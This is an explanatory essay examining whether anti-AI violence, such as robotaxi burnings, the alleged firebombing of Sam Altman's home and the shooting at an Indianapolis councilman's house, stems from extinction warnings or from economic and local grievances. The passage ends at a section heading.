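# Whether anti-AI vandalism and threats stem from doom rhetoric or economic grievance

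## The attacks on driverless taxis and what is known of their motives

Since 2024, people in the United States have attacked several kinds of targets connected with artificial intelligence (AI). Crowds have burned driverless taxis. Someone attacked the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and someone else shot at the house of an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data center, where computers train and run AI systems. Staff at AI companies have received threats.

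Two explanations dominate the public argument about these attacks. The first is that they stem from warnings that advanced AI may kill or permanently disempower humanity. Critics call these warnings "doom rhetoric", while the people who issue them usually speak of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or an irreversible collapse of humanity's prospects. According to this explanation, someone who hears the warnings and believes that a company is about to end the world may decide that arson is a proportionate response. The second explanation is that the attacks stem from grievance, a sense of injustice over jobs, wealth, surveillance, or local problems such as noise, water and power prices.

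The dispute is heated partly because each explanation assigns blame. If warnings of extinction drive the violence, the researchers and campaigners who issue them bear some responsibility, and the remedy is to change what they say and how they say it. If grievance drives it, responsibility shifts to the companies and the officials who approved their plans, and the remedy is more likely to be job protection, privacy law or local say over new projects. Both sides therefore have a stake in how the public explains the attacks. Some cases may fit neither explanation, because the attacker may have no view about AI, as with a teenager setting off a firework at a street party or a person in a mental health crisis who kicks in a windshield.

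People have attacked robotaxis many times since 2017. Most of the cars belong to Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

### What would show a motive

The best evidence of motive is what the attacker said or wrote, especially before the attack, when they had no reason yet to seek a lighter sentence. Court findings are the next best evidence because courts test claims, but a vandalism case depends mainly on who did the damage and how much it cost, and prosecutors can win without explaining why the defendant did it.

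The choice of target is weaker evidence of motive. Someone who walks past ten parked cars to slash the tires of a Waymo has singled out Waymo, but may have done so because of jobs, because of cameras, or because no one was in the car to fight back. The setting is weaker still. A fire at a protest probably has something to do with the protest, but crowds also burn whatever is nearby. The weakest evidence is guesses by journalists, politicians, activists and company spokespeople, which make up a good deal of the published commentary on robotaxi attacks.

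Both explanations have to meet the same standard of evidence. A labor organizer's post about robotaxis is no better evidence of an arsonist's motive than an extinction warning the arsonist may never have read.

### Chinatown, February 2024

On the evening of Saturday, 10 February 2024, as Lunar New Year crowds filled San Francisco's Chinatown, people surrounded an empty Waymo on the 700 block of Jackson Street. *Robotaxi vandalized, set ablaze in San Francisco's Chinatown*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that they scrawled graffiti on the car and broke its windows, one of them with a skateboard. Then someone threw a firework inside, and the car burned as spectators filmed it. Nobody was hurt. The closest thing to a statement from the crowd is in the video, where, according to the business news site Quartz, one person shouts for the others to set the car alight but gives no reason.

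The San Francisco Police Department announced in *SFPD Autonomous Vehicle Arson Update 24-034* (2024) that investigators had identified a 14-year-old boy as the suspect in the arson and had searched his home on 27 March. The district attorney filed charges, but the police have not publicly explained the motive. California keeps most juvenile court records closed, so a fuller account may never appear. Even a full confession would explain only the motive for the firework, not the motives of the many other people who had already attacked the car. In the City of San Francisco's *Mayor London Breed on the Arson Incident of an Autonomous Vehicle* (2024), Breed, then the mayor, blamed "a reckless few" and called the burning an isolated incident. That was as much a guess as the theories of a popular revolt against AI.

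Those theories had a basis in local history. In August 2023, state regulators allowed Waymo and its rival Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, to carry paying passengers throughout San Francisco, despite objections from first responders (Automotive Dive, 2024). On 2 October, a human driver's car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise lost its state permits after allegedly misleading regulators about the severity of the crash, according to the public broadcaster KQED.

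Complaints about the cars were common before the accident. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) collected accounts of driverless cars running red lights and stop signs. One objector had watched a car go around a fire truck and park in a bus stop. The study covers people who complained about the cars rather than people who attacked them, so it can show which grievances existed but cannot link any of them to a particular fire.

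The dispute over driverless cars was also about jobs. Days before the fire, Dave Cortese, a state senator whose bill would have given cities more control over the cars, warned that the country could face its worst depression ever without laws to protect work. The Teamsters, a union that represents many drivers, praised the bill.

All of this gave San Franciscans plausible reasons to dislike Waymos, but it is unclear whether the people on Jackson Street had any of those reasons in mind. Traffic safety activists who set out to protest the cars the year before had acted differently. They placed traffic cones on the hoods, which immobilized the cars but did little damage.

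### Los Angeles, June 2025

The setting of the Los Angeles burnings on 8 June 2025 is more informative about motive, because they took place at a protest against raids by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants. According to a Los Angeles Times report on ArcaMax, a small, peaceful demonstration began on Alameda Street on the day the National Guard arrived in the city. Guard members and federal officers used tear gas and smoke bombs on a crowd outside a detention center, and more protesters arrived. Some people set Waymos on fire near Olvera Street, and others threw objects at highway patrol officers on the freeway below.

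De Guzman and Sutherland (2025) reported in *Why Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Became a Target of Protesters in Los Angeles* that a group approached a row of parked Waymos, smashed their windows, slashed their tires, painted anti-ICE slogans on them and set them on fire.

Published counts differ because they measure different things. *Waymo Robotaxis Torched in LA Protests* (Ticong, 2025) reports that five or more cars were burned across downtown and the Boyle Heights neighborhood. *At least 6 Waymo autonomous vehicles have been vandalized amid anti-ICE protests* (Mathews, 2025) gives the company's figure of at least six, which includes every car damaged over several days, whether or not it burned. A photo or early report showing fewer burning cars is consistent with both counts.

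Surveillance was the explanation that commentators discussed most. Waymo's cars film their surroundings in every direction, and police have asked for the footage. 404 Media's *Waymo Pauses Service in Downtown LA Neighborhood* (2025) reported that the Los Angeles police had obtained video from a Waymo while investigating a hit-and-run by another driver. Waymo said that it generally requires a warrant, subpoena or court order, and narrows or contests requests it finds too broad.

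The complaint about surveillance has a factual basis and suits a protest against a law enforcement agency, but it is unclear whether the protesters themselves made it. De Guzman and Sutherland attributed to social media users the idea that protesters saw the cars as part of a police surveillance state. The slogans that reporters described on the cars were about ICE and did not mention cameras. 404 Media, which had broken the story about the hit-and-run footage, said it did not know why anyone had burned any particular Waymo.

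Resentment of technology companies has similar support as a motive. Elise Joshi, a climate and labor organizer, wrote on X that politicians were using Waymo as an excuse to cut public transit and that she prayed for the company's downfall. Ticong mentioned residents who associate the cars with gentrification. These opinions come from people explaining or defending the fires, and there is no evidence that any of them set the fires. The evidence for a jobs motive is weaker here. Taxi and truck drivers in Los Angeles had worried about Waymo's arrival in 2024, but the protest was not about their work.

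Convenience may explain the attacks better than any of these theories. A robotaxi has no driver who could be hurt or fight back. De Guzman and Sutherland cited a Wall Street Journal report that people wrecked the cars partly to block traffic, an old protest tactic. A burning car with spinning sensors is also striking to look at, and clips of the fires spread widely. Samuel Sinyangwe, a racial justice organizer, asked online why anyone would call it violence to burn a "robot car" while police were shooting people with rubber bullets. By that reasoning, a crowd might think it acceptable to destroy a Waymo, whatever its members think of AI. Mathews noted that people had also wrecked Lime electric scooters, which don't replace drivers.

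Waymo said it had "no reason to believe" anyone had singled out its cars, some of which had been completing drop-offs nearby. Heise's *Vandalism* relayed a similar remark from the company to CBS News, that the cars were there by chance. Waymo has a commercial interest in that reading, since deliberate targeting would worry riders, but it also knows better than anyone how its cars came to be on those streets. Its statement is therefore stronger evidence about why the cars were there than about whether the crowd targeted them, since a crowd can still pick out a car that arrived by chance from the other vehicles around it.

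Prosecutions have not established the motive for the attacks. The Los Angeles Times, in *Protester charged with throwing 'destructive device' at CHP from freeway overpass* (2025), reported about 50 county and federal cases from the first ten days of protest. The cases it described involved attacks on police officers. The graffiti on the cars is therefore the most direct evidence of motive, and it points to immigration enforcement.

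### Lone attackers and smaller incidents, 2024 to 2026

Attackers who act alone might be expected to have clearer motives than a crowd. Few of them have explained themselves.

In June 2024 someone slashed the tires of 20 Waymos in San Francisco over three days. According to the San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Makes Arrest in Serial Vandalism Case Involving Autonomous Vehicles 24-072* (2024), officers traced the attacks to a 36-year-old in an overdue rental car. When a tow truck came for the rental, the suspect slashed the tires of both vehicles, broke their windows, and then vandalized five occupied vehicles along the waterfront. These later attacks make the case look less like a campaign against one company. The San Francisco District Attorney (2024) brought 17 counts of vandalism, and the defendant pleaded not guilty. The public defender told KQED that the client was "in need of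 help and not jail".

Waymo sued the same person for about $88,000, Dodds reported in The Independent. In a second suit, it accused a Tesla owner of deliberately ramming one of its cars and threatening the company's representative.

In a similar case the following summer, San Francisco prosecutors accused a 45-year-old man of four attacks on Waymo vehicles between 4 July and 11 August (San Francisco District Attorney, *Man Charged in Connection With Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles*, 2025). In one, he allegedly put a cone over a car's sensors, a method activists had used earlier. In the last, he allegedly "yelled incoherently" and stomped in the windshield with a passenger inside. He was already facing other felony charges, one of which also involved a damaged Waymo. The repetition suggests some fixation on the cars, but prosecutors gave no motive.

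Several other incidents come with even less information:

- In January 2025 people broke the windows of an empty Waymo in the Beverly Grove area of Los Angeles and tore off its doors.
- Vandals struck in Los Angeles again on a weekend in late October 2025, according to O'Kane (2025), in *Waymo co-CEO on robotaxi vandalism*. The company's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, promised to pursue the people responsible.
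- In May 2026 two people attacked a Waymo in San Francisco's Marina district for about ten minutes with a rider trapped in the front seat. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reported that Waymo later refused to give the rider its video of the attack.
- In July 2026 Los Angeles police arrested a shirtless man who had climbed onto a Waymo and pulled equipment from its roof, an episode covered in MyNewsLA's *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026).

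The cars continued to irritate residents. Waymos froze at dark traffic signals during a San Francisco power outage in December 2025. On 4 July 2026 they blocked streets after the fireworks, which prompted Mayor Daniel Lurie to ask the state for new rules. Barmann covered these failures alongside the Marina attack but did not connect them to the attackers' motives.

The strongest hint of a labor motive comes from Denver, where Waymo began service in September 2026. A man in a Toyota Corolla has repeatedly pulled in front of Waymos, boxed them in with traffic cones and thrown eggs at them. Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, put the total at about 30 incidents by early December. The Corolla is registered to a company that leases cars to rideshare drivers. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, inferred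 that the man may be a driver who resents the cars replacing him, but conceded that his motives are unclear. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on a vehicle registration, and police have not publicly identified the man or reported any explanation from him. Prosecutors doubted that throwing eggs was a crime because they saw no damage, so he may never have to explain his motive in court.

### Arizona, 2017 and 2018

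The clearest statements from attackers are also the oldest. Waymo began testing vans in Chandler, near Phoenix, in 2017, with a backup driver at the wheel. Within two years, people had attacked the vans at least 21 times, according to The New York Times' *Wielding Rocks and Knives, Arizonans Attack Self-Driving Cars*. One man waved a revolver at a van and its backup driver. He told police he "despises" driverless cars and cited the death of a woman hit by a self-driving Uber in nearby Tempe in March 2018.

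Another man received a police warning after reports that he had tried to run the vans off the road in his Jeep. He told The New York Times that the company could test elsewhere. His wife said he found it "entertaining" to brake hard in front of the vans, a remark the Phoenix New Times also reported. City officials were hearing complaints about safety and possible job losses, but the two men's reported remarks were about safety and the use of their town as a test site.

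These attacks took place about five years before warnings of extinction from AI reached a mass audience in 2023, so hostility to driverless cars, including armed hostility, evidently did not need those warnings. The warnings may have added to it since, but a count of incidents cannot show whether they did. The available totals cover only single cities or episodes, and driverless cars now travel much farther. Waymo's vans drove some 25,000 miles a day in Arizona in 2018. Stumpf put the current national figure at about 4 million miles a week, more than twenty times the 2018 rate, so attacks could have multiplied even if the public had grown no angrier.

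None of the reports on these attacks, from Chandler to Denver, attributes a fear of human extinction to an attacker, and there is no direct evidence of a labor or privacy motive either. The registration in the Denver case is circumstantial evidence of a labor motive, and a privacy motive would make sense in the setting of the Los Angeles fires. An attacker's membership in a group that campaigns against extinction from AI would be about equally strong evidence of a fear of extinction, but no such link has surfaced in a robotaxi case. The words that attackers left behind were about a pedestrian's death, unwanted testing and ICE. No motive is on record for the Chinatown fire or most of the lone attacks, so these cases favor neither explanation.

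## The case that warnings of extinction drive the violence

The people who burned robotaxis left almost no explanation, but a man charged by San Francisco prosecutors in April 2026 had allegedly written down his reasons, under a title that mentioned "our impending extinction". Within days, some Silicon Valley figures accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026).

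The accusation is that warnings of extinction can lead listeners to conclude on their own that violence is justified, even if no one has called for it. Most people accept that force can be justified to stop a killer who is about to act. A listener who believes that a few named executives will soon cause everyone's death, and that no government will stop them in time, can come to see an attack on one of them as defense of others.

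Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, applied this argument to campaigners in an interview for Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). When prominent figures such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, keep insisting that extinction is imminent, she said, nobody should be surprised that someone takes extreme action. She thinks the danger is greatest for young, anxious followers looking for a purpose, who can come to accept violence for a cause without hearing any explicit call for it. She wants the people "fueling AI panic" to accept responsibility for where it leads, though she did not tell Goldman what they should say instead.

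Jordyn Abrams, a research fellow at George Washington University's Program on Extremism, argues in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (2026) that people who expect an apocalypse tolerate more risk and may feel that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. She compares AI fears with the end-times beliefs of the Islamic State and the views of Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who justified his bombings as a way to avert the disaster he expected from modern technology. She wants AI leaders to remain open about risks but to describe them in factual, sober language.

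Abrams's comparisons show that apocalyptic belief can accompany violence, but a 2022 poll she cited suggests that it rarely leads to violence. Nearly 40 percent of Americans in the poll said they were living in the end times, and hardly any of them have attacked anyone. She also pointed to the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat and embraced violence to stop it. Abrams did not report that any of the six people worked on AI, so the case is better evidence that someone can both see AI as a threat and embrace violence than that the belief about AI led to the killings.

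Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, made a less specific complaint. He told the San Francisco Standard that some of the public conversation about AI is "not necessarily responsible" and has consequences, as quoted in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'* (Angelo, 2026). He criticized "doomers" for their dark view, and also people who promise that everyone will soon be painting watercolors at a beach house. He wants AI companies to explain better how the technology will benefit families and society. That would also help OpenAI sell its products, which is a reason to treat his diagnosis with caution, though he could still be right.

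### The attack on Sam Altman's home

All three spoke after the arrest of Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, near Houston. He attended community college and worked part-time at a pizzeria. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has yet tested the prosecutors' account.

In an affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (2026), FBI agent Villalobos alleges that Moreno-Gama traveled from Texas to San Francisco and threw an incendiary device at Altman's property at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026. The device started a fire on top of a driveway gate but injured no one. At about 5 a.m. he allegedly arrived at OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break through the glass doors and told security staff that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there. According to *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, in the technology newsletter Platformer, OpenAI said that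 a shooting near Altman's property soon afterward was unrelated.

Officers allegedly found a three-part document on Moreno-Gama. In the first part, "Your Last Warning", he allegedly wrote that he had "killed/attempted to kill" Altman and that he had to "lead by example" if he was going to urge others to kill. He also listed the names and addresses of people who appeared to be chief executives, board members and investors of AI companies. The second part, "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction", was about the danger of AI to humanity. The third was a letter telling Altman, if he survived, to take it as a divine sign to redeem himself. Villalobos added that Moreno-Gama appears to have emailed a similar version of the document to people at his former college on the day of the attack.

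If the document is authentic, it is far better evidence of motive than anything in the robotaxi cases. The words "killed/attempted to kill" leave the outcome open, which suggests he wrote them before the attack. None of the passages in the affidavit mentions jobs, inequality or power bills. But Villalobos quoted only a few lines, to justify an arrest, and the full text may contain other complaints.

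Moreno-Gama's earlier statements are consistent with the document. Reporters for the podcast *The Last Invention* interviewed him before the attack, and Abrams reported that Moreno-Gama told them AI would probably end the human race. On Discord, a chat platform, he used the alias "Butlerian Jihadist", after the crusade against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'* quoted posts in which he called the course of AI "a race to the grave". On 3 December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

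The SF District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) lists eight state counts concerning the home, including the two for attempted murder, and three concerning the headquarters, including attempted arson of an occupied building. The district attorney alleges that the defendant arrived with a gun, a knife and a list of targets. Newsday (2026) reported that the state charges carry sentences from 19 years to life.

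Federal prosecutors separately charged him with attempted destruction of property by means of explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm, which under federal law includes incendiary devices. U.S. Attorney Craig Missakian said in his office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that the office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials.

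Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May, and a judge later refused to release him before trial. In June, police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout, because they suspected she might have helped him (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). The latest available news of the case is from 8 July, when a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*).

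### PauseAI's reply

The Discord server where Moreno-Gama posted belongs to PauseAI, a group founded in the Netherlands in 2023 that campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI, so some commentators called him a PauseAI activist. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) denies this. He had joined the public server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages, but he had no role in the group and attended none of its events. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, though moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as the group usually does after a ban, but stopped when colleagues realized that investigators might need them.

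PauseAI's statement responds well to the claim that the group organized or encouraged the attack, but less well to Weiss-Blatt's argument that a frightening message can radicalize people at the edge of a movement, where no organizer is watching them. She has in mind followers like someone who reads a forum for two years and rarely posts.

PauseAI's second argument does answer her. The group says that frightened people look for something to do, that a movement with protests and petitions gives them a peaceful option, and that without it they would be desperate and alone, with no one to urge restraint. Both sides can cite Moreno-Gama. He allegedly chose violence even though he knew about a peaceful movement, but he had barely taken part in that movement, so his case cannot show whether deeper involvement would have restrained him or made him more extreme.

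Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who studies anti-technology extremism, objects to grouping such campaigns with violent ones. He told Goldman that people who want to regulate or pause a technology are clearly distinct from people who want to destroy it by force. He thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of campaign groups, and that ignoring their concerns can feed resentment. He wants the authorities and the industry to engage with the campaigners, whom Weiss-Blatt sees as a source of radicalization.

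His distinction separates the groups' aims, but a person can move from one group to the other. Newsday reported that Moreno-Gama's lawyer, Diamond Ward, described him as someone who had publicly advocated "peaceful measures" against the danger of AI. If both she and the prosecutors are right, he shared the campaigners' fear for some time before he allegedly abandoned their methods.

### Illness and ideology

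Ward attributes the change to illness. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) reported that she said at his first court appearance that he had been in an acute mental health crisis. His parents said they had been trying to get him effective treatment, according to the same article. By July she was calling the crisis acute psychosis, a loss of touch with reality. ABC7 San Francisco reported that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which suspends prosecution while the defendant receives treatment. The defense was not seeking it for the time being.

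Prosecutors answered at the bail hearing that he had spent weeks arranging a car, a gun and the journey from Texas, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. They also complained that most of their copy of the doctor's report was blacked out. Ward said he had started seeing a psychiatrist in February and had more than one diagnosis. Judge Kenneth Wine accepted that he might be seriously ill but kept him in custody as a danger to the public, partly because of the "lengthy" preparation.

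The planning makes a sudden break with reality less likely, but it does not rule out psychosis, since a person with a delusion may pursue it methodically for weeks. Psychosis would not rule out ideology either, because an attack can require both. Illness might make a distant threat feel immediate, or weaken the restraint that keeps other frightened people from violence. A belief about AI might determine whom the person fears and where he goes. If both were necessary here, Moreno-Gama might have stayed home had he been well, and might never have thought of Altman had he not feared extinction.

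The dates give some support to a mixed explanation. He joined PauseAI's server nearly two years before he first saw the psychiatrist, so his interest in the subject probably did not begin with the crisis. His post about midnight came only about two months before that appointment, and he may already have been ill when he wrote it, since people are often ill for some time before they seek help. The public evidence does not yet show when the illness began.

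The argument about rhetoric depends on what he would have done if he had never heard the warnings. If his illness would have led him to attack someone else over some other fear, the warnings determined the target but did not add to the amount of violence. They added an attack only if he would otherwise have harmed no one. A trial is unlikely to settle this, because the court can decide what he did, what he intended and perhaps whether he was sane without deciding where his beliefs came from.

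### The threat against OpenAI staff in November 2025

Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that warning signs had preceded the Altman attack, including a lockdown at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters about five months earlier. Callers had told the police that Sam Kirchner, a 27-year-old activist, was threatening to go to the company's offices to "murder people", Goldman reported. No attack followed, and as of April 2026 Kirchner was missing.

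Kirchner was much closer to organized activism than Moreno-Gama. He and Guido Reichstadter belonged to PauseAI until Holly Elmore, who leads its separate American organization, expelled them because they wanted to engage in illegal civil disobedience. In 2024 they founded Stop AI, which protests at the headquarters of AI companies. Before he disappeared, Kirchner allegedly assaulted one of the group's leaders in an internal dispute, during which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. Stop AI said that it removed both founders in 2025 and that it has always been nonviolent.

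The movement would find it harder to dismiss this case as the act of a stranger than Moreno-Gama's, because Kirchner, the man accused, had helped found one of its groups. But there is less evidence of motive. Callers reported the threat, and Goldman's account includes no statement from Kirchner about why he might have made it. If he did, he may have been motivated by fear of AI, the quarrel with his colleagues, or both. The quarrel itself could have been about how far to go in stopping AI.

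Stop AI said that Moreno-Gama also joined its public forum, introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. When someone answered with a firm yes, he stopped posting, several months before the attack. The rule kept talk of violence off the forum but, if the charges are true, it evidently did not change his mind. Valerie Sizemore, one of the group's current leaders, argued that the attack made nonviolent organizing more important because such organizing gives people "something other than violence to do".

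### Whether the belief justifies violence

Well-known people who warn of extinction condemned the attack. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose 2023 open letter inspired PauseAI's name, called it indefensible in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). Several others argued that violence would fail. David Krueger, an AI researcher, said that terrorism would discredit the movement and give governments a reason to crack down on dissent. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, said that once people start killing in the name of a cause, leaders who support it feel like cowards giving in to terrorists. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, collected these statements.

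The step from fear to violence is weak because force counts as defense only if it has some chance of stopping the threat. Several companies are building advanced AI, so if one chief executive died, the others would carry on, probably with more public sympathy. A person can therefore believe all the warnings and still have no case for an attack.

The AI Daily Brief also relayed an anonymous X account's objection that these condemnations rest mainly on costs and benefits. If the only thing wrong with an attack is that it would not work, someone who thinks it would work has no reason to hold back. That is a fair criticism of Krueger's and Soares's remarks as the newsletter quoted them, but not of every condemnation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who often writes about the risk of extinction, anticipated it in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, where he wrote that such violence would be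 immoral even if it were effective. Anyone who accepts this has a reason not to attack, whatever they believe about AI.

### Warnings from the executives themselves

Campaigners and leaders of AI companies have both issued these warnings. Elon Musk said in 2014 that AI developers were "summoning the demon". In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

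"The fear and anxiety about AI is justified," Altman wrote in a post hours after the attack, and he asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Platformer, whose author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, replied that the appeal was unconvincing from someone who had spent a decade warning about AI. Platformer argued that if the executives still believe what they have said, it is unclear what de-escalation would mean.

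Platformer also argued that people are less likely to turn to violence if they think they can restrain AI companies through votes and laws. Altman's post endorsed the democratic process, but OpenAI had lobbied against a California safety bill and to weaken the European Union's AI Act, and had backed an Illinois bill that would limit its liability for serious harm. People who hear that AI is dangerous and that it will arrive however they vote may conclude that lawful action is useless, and that belief is one of the steps from fear to violence. Campaigners who tell people to write to their legislators are encouraging the belief that lawful action can work.

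None of this refutes the claim that warnings of extinction can drive violence. If a warning from Yudkowsky can frighten a vulnerable listener into an attack, so can one from Altman, perhaps more easily, because Altman runs the company concerned. The reply extends the blame to technology leaders, as Abrams had already done, since most of the apocalyptic statements she quoted came from them. It does weaken the case for blaming activists in particular, because the public evidence does not show whose warnings persuaded Moreno-Gama, and if campaigners stopped issuing warnings, he or anyone like him could still find the same message in executives' speeches and essays.

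It also exposes a problem with asking people to tone down their warnings, because an accurate warning can still push someone toward violence. Speakers who believe the danger is real would have to mislead the public to remove the fear entirely, so Abrams asks for sober language rather than silence. That may reduce panic, but a listener might still take a calm statement that AI could kill everyone as a reason to attack.

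Executives have issued economic warnings as well. Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, predicted that it would automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. Angelo argued that such forecasts are partly responsible for the backlash against AI. If so, rhetoric and grievance can both explain the same attack, because a person who attacks an AI company after hearing that AI will take his job is responding both to what executives said and to fear for his livelihood.

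## The case that jobs, inequality and local burdens drive the violence

People who attribute the violence to grievance point to harms that are already visible, such as a lost commission, a higher power bill or an industrial building next to the public library. Most people who suffer such harms complain, vote, sue or organize. On this view, a few turn to violence when those efforts seem useless and they can name a company or an official to blame, whether or not they have heard claims that AI could end the world.

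In *Online response to the attack on Sam Altman's house* (2026), Roytburg quoted Alex Hanna, who studies the social effects of AI. Hanna said workers are angry because they feel threatened, consumers because they got less than companies promised, and others because someone they know has used AI against them. She thinks most angry people are ordinary consumers, and that lumping them with the "fringe" who fear extinction misses what drives the backlash. But her account is about anger, which is far more common than violence.

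In *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Boston College economist Aleksandar Tomic said the attacks reminded him of the upheaval of the late 1800s, when technology also moved faster than the institutions meant to protect people from its effects. He conceded that the man who attacked Altman's home was most likely just "a disturbed individual".

### The Luddite comparison

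The best-known historical parallel is the Luddites, English textile workers who began breaking machines in 1811. In *Blood in the Machine* (2023), the technology journalist Brian Merchant argues that they objected to employers using machines to cut pay and make inferior goods, not to technology itself. Many of them operated machines for a living. They had few lawful ways to resist, since the Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 had banned trade unions. Merchant sees a similar conflict between today's technology companies and the workers whose pay and conditions they control.

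On 11 March 1811 soldiers broke up a demonstration in Nottingham by stocking makers who wanted work and better pay. That night rioters broke about 60 knitting frames in the nearby village of Arnold, as the historian E. P. Thompson recounted in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963). By the usual estimate, about a thousand frames had been broken in the region by February 1812. These rioters, known as Luddites, left much better evidence of their motives than the people who burned Waymos. They sent employers letters listing their demands, signed in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd, and they often spared the frames of employers who paid the customary rates.

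Historians disagree about how far the movement went beyond wages. Thompson found revolutionary politics in it, whereas Malcolm Thomis, in *The Luddites* (1970), treated it mainly as an industrial dispute. Eric Hobsbawm called this kind of machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot", because workers wrecked machines to put pressure on the owner, whether or not they objected to the machines themselves. The stocking frame was more than 200 years old by 1811, so the Nottinghamshire knitters were not resisting a new invention. The Yorkshire cloth finishers, who joined in 1812, are a closer parallel to workers facing automation because machines could replace them.

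The Luddite comparison shows that economic grievance can produce organized sabotage without any belief in an apocalypse, but it is less helpful for explaining a lone attacker today. The Luddites shared a trade, knew the employers they were fighting and could hope to win better terms by breaking machines. Nobody has shown any of that about the people who attacked robotaxis or Altman's home.

### The shooting at Ron Gibson's home

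The clearest case for a local grievance comes from Indianapolis. Ron Gibson, a third-term Democrat on the City-County Council, supported a data center in Martindale-Brightwood, a neighborhood in his district. The developer, Metrobloks, planned a two-building, $500 million project on 14 long-vacant acres, according to Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026). Gibson said the project was smaller than others in the city and would turn blight into opportunity.

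Many of his constituents disagreed. Martindale-Brightwood is a historically Black neighborhood where past industry left pollution, including lead in the soil, Gizmodo reported. The site is close to homes, a library and one of the area's few grocery stores. *Residents leave data center meeting with more questions than answers* (Benson, 2026) describes how residents kept objecting over the following months to pollution, rising utility costs and tax breaks for the developer. Cierra Johnson, who leads a neighborhood group, told Benson she had considered moving away to protect her family's health and safety.

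The Metropolitan Development Commission, which decides rezoning requests, voted on the disputed project on 1 April 2026. The crowd booed Gibson when he got up to speak. He said construction would support about 300 jobs over three years. When someone asked opponents of the project to stand, most of the room did, but the commission approved the project, according to CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times*.

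At about 12:45 a.m. on the following Monday, 6 April, someone fired 13 rounds at Gibson's front door. His eight-year-old son was at home, and neither of them was hurt. Gibson told Mirror Indy (2026) that the bullets had struck steps from the table where the boy had played with Legos the day before. A note in a zip-closed bag on the doorstep read "NO DATA CENTERS". The police called the shooting an isolated, targeted incident, and the FBI joined the investigation. In April the police had not identified a suspect, and no arrest or charge has become public since.

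Protect Martindale-Brightwood, a residents' group that opposes the project, condemned the shooting and said it had nothing to do with the note. Axios reported that opposition to data centers in the county had been widespread but had not turned violent before the shooting.

The timing fits the idea that people turn to violence when lawful objection seems hopeless. The opponents had filled a public meeting and lost. The full council still had to approve the rezoning, but Gibson had said he would not ask for a separate vote on it, so it would be bundled with other items and almost certainly pass. Leaders of a coalition of Black clergy told WRTV that the coalition had asked the mayor's office for a meeting at least three times and never got one (*Black Church Coalition demands halt to incentives for data centers*).

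But opponents still had other ways to object. The clergy responded by promising to organize against officials who had backed the project, and opponents have since campaigned to unseat Gibson and other councilors, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *Data centers fuel campaigns against incumbent Indy councilors* (2026). Elsewhere on the city's east side, the developer DC Blox withdrew a request for $113 million in tax breaks in December (Weddle, 2026, *DC Blox drops request for $113 million in tax breaks*). The elected council had seemed ready to reject that request, according to *Martindale Brightwood Residents Face Unelected Board in Data Center Tax Fight* (2026), from the local site Focal News. Metrobloks' tax breaks need approval only from the appointed commission, which is due to consider them on 16 December, and the project also faces a lawsuit over land use. Lawful opposition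 in Indianapolis has therefore been slow and uneven but not hopeless, though whoever shot at Gibson's door may not have known or cared.

### A large and mostly lawful movement

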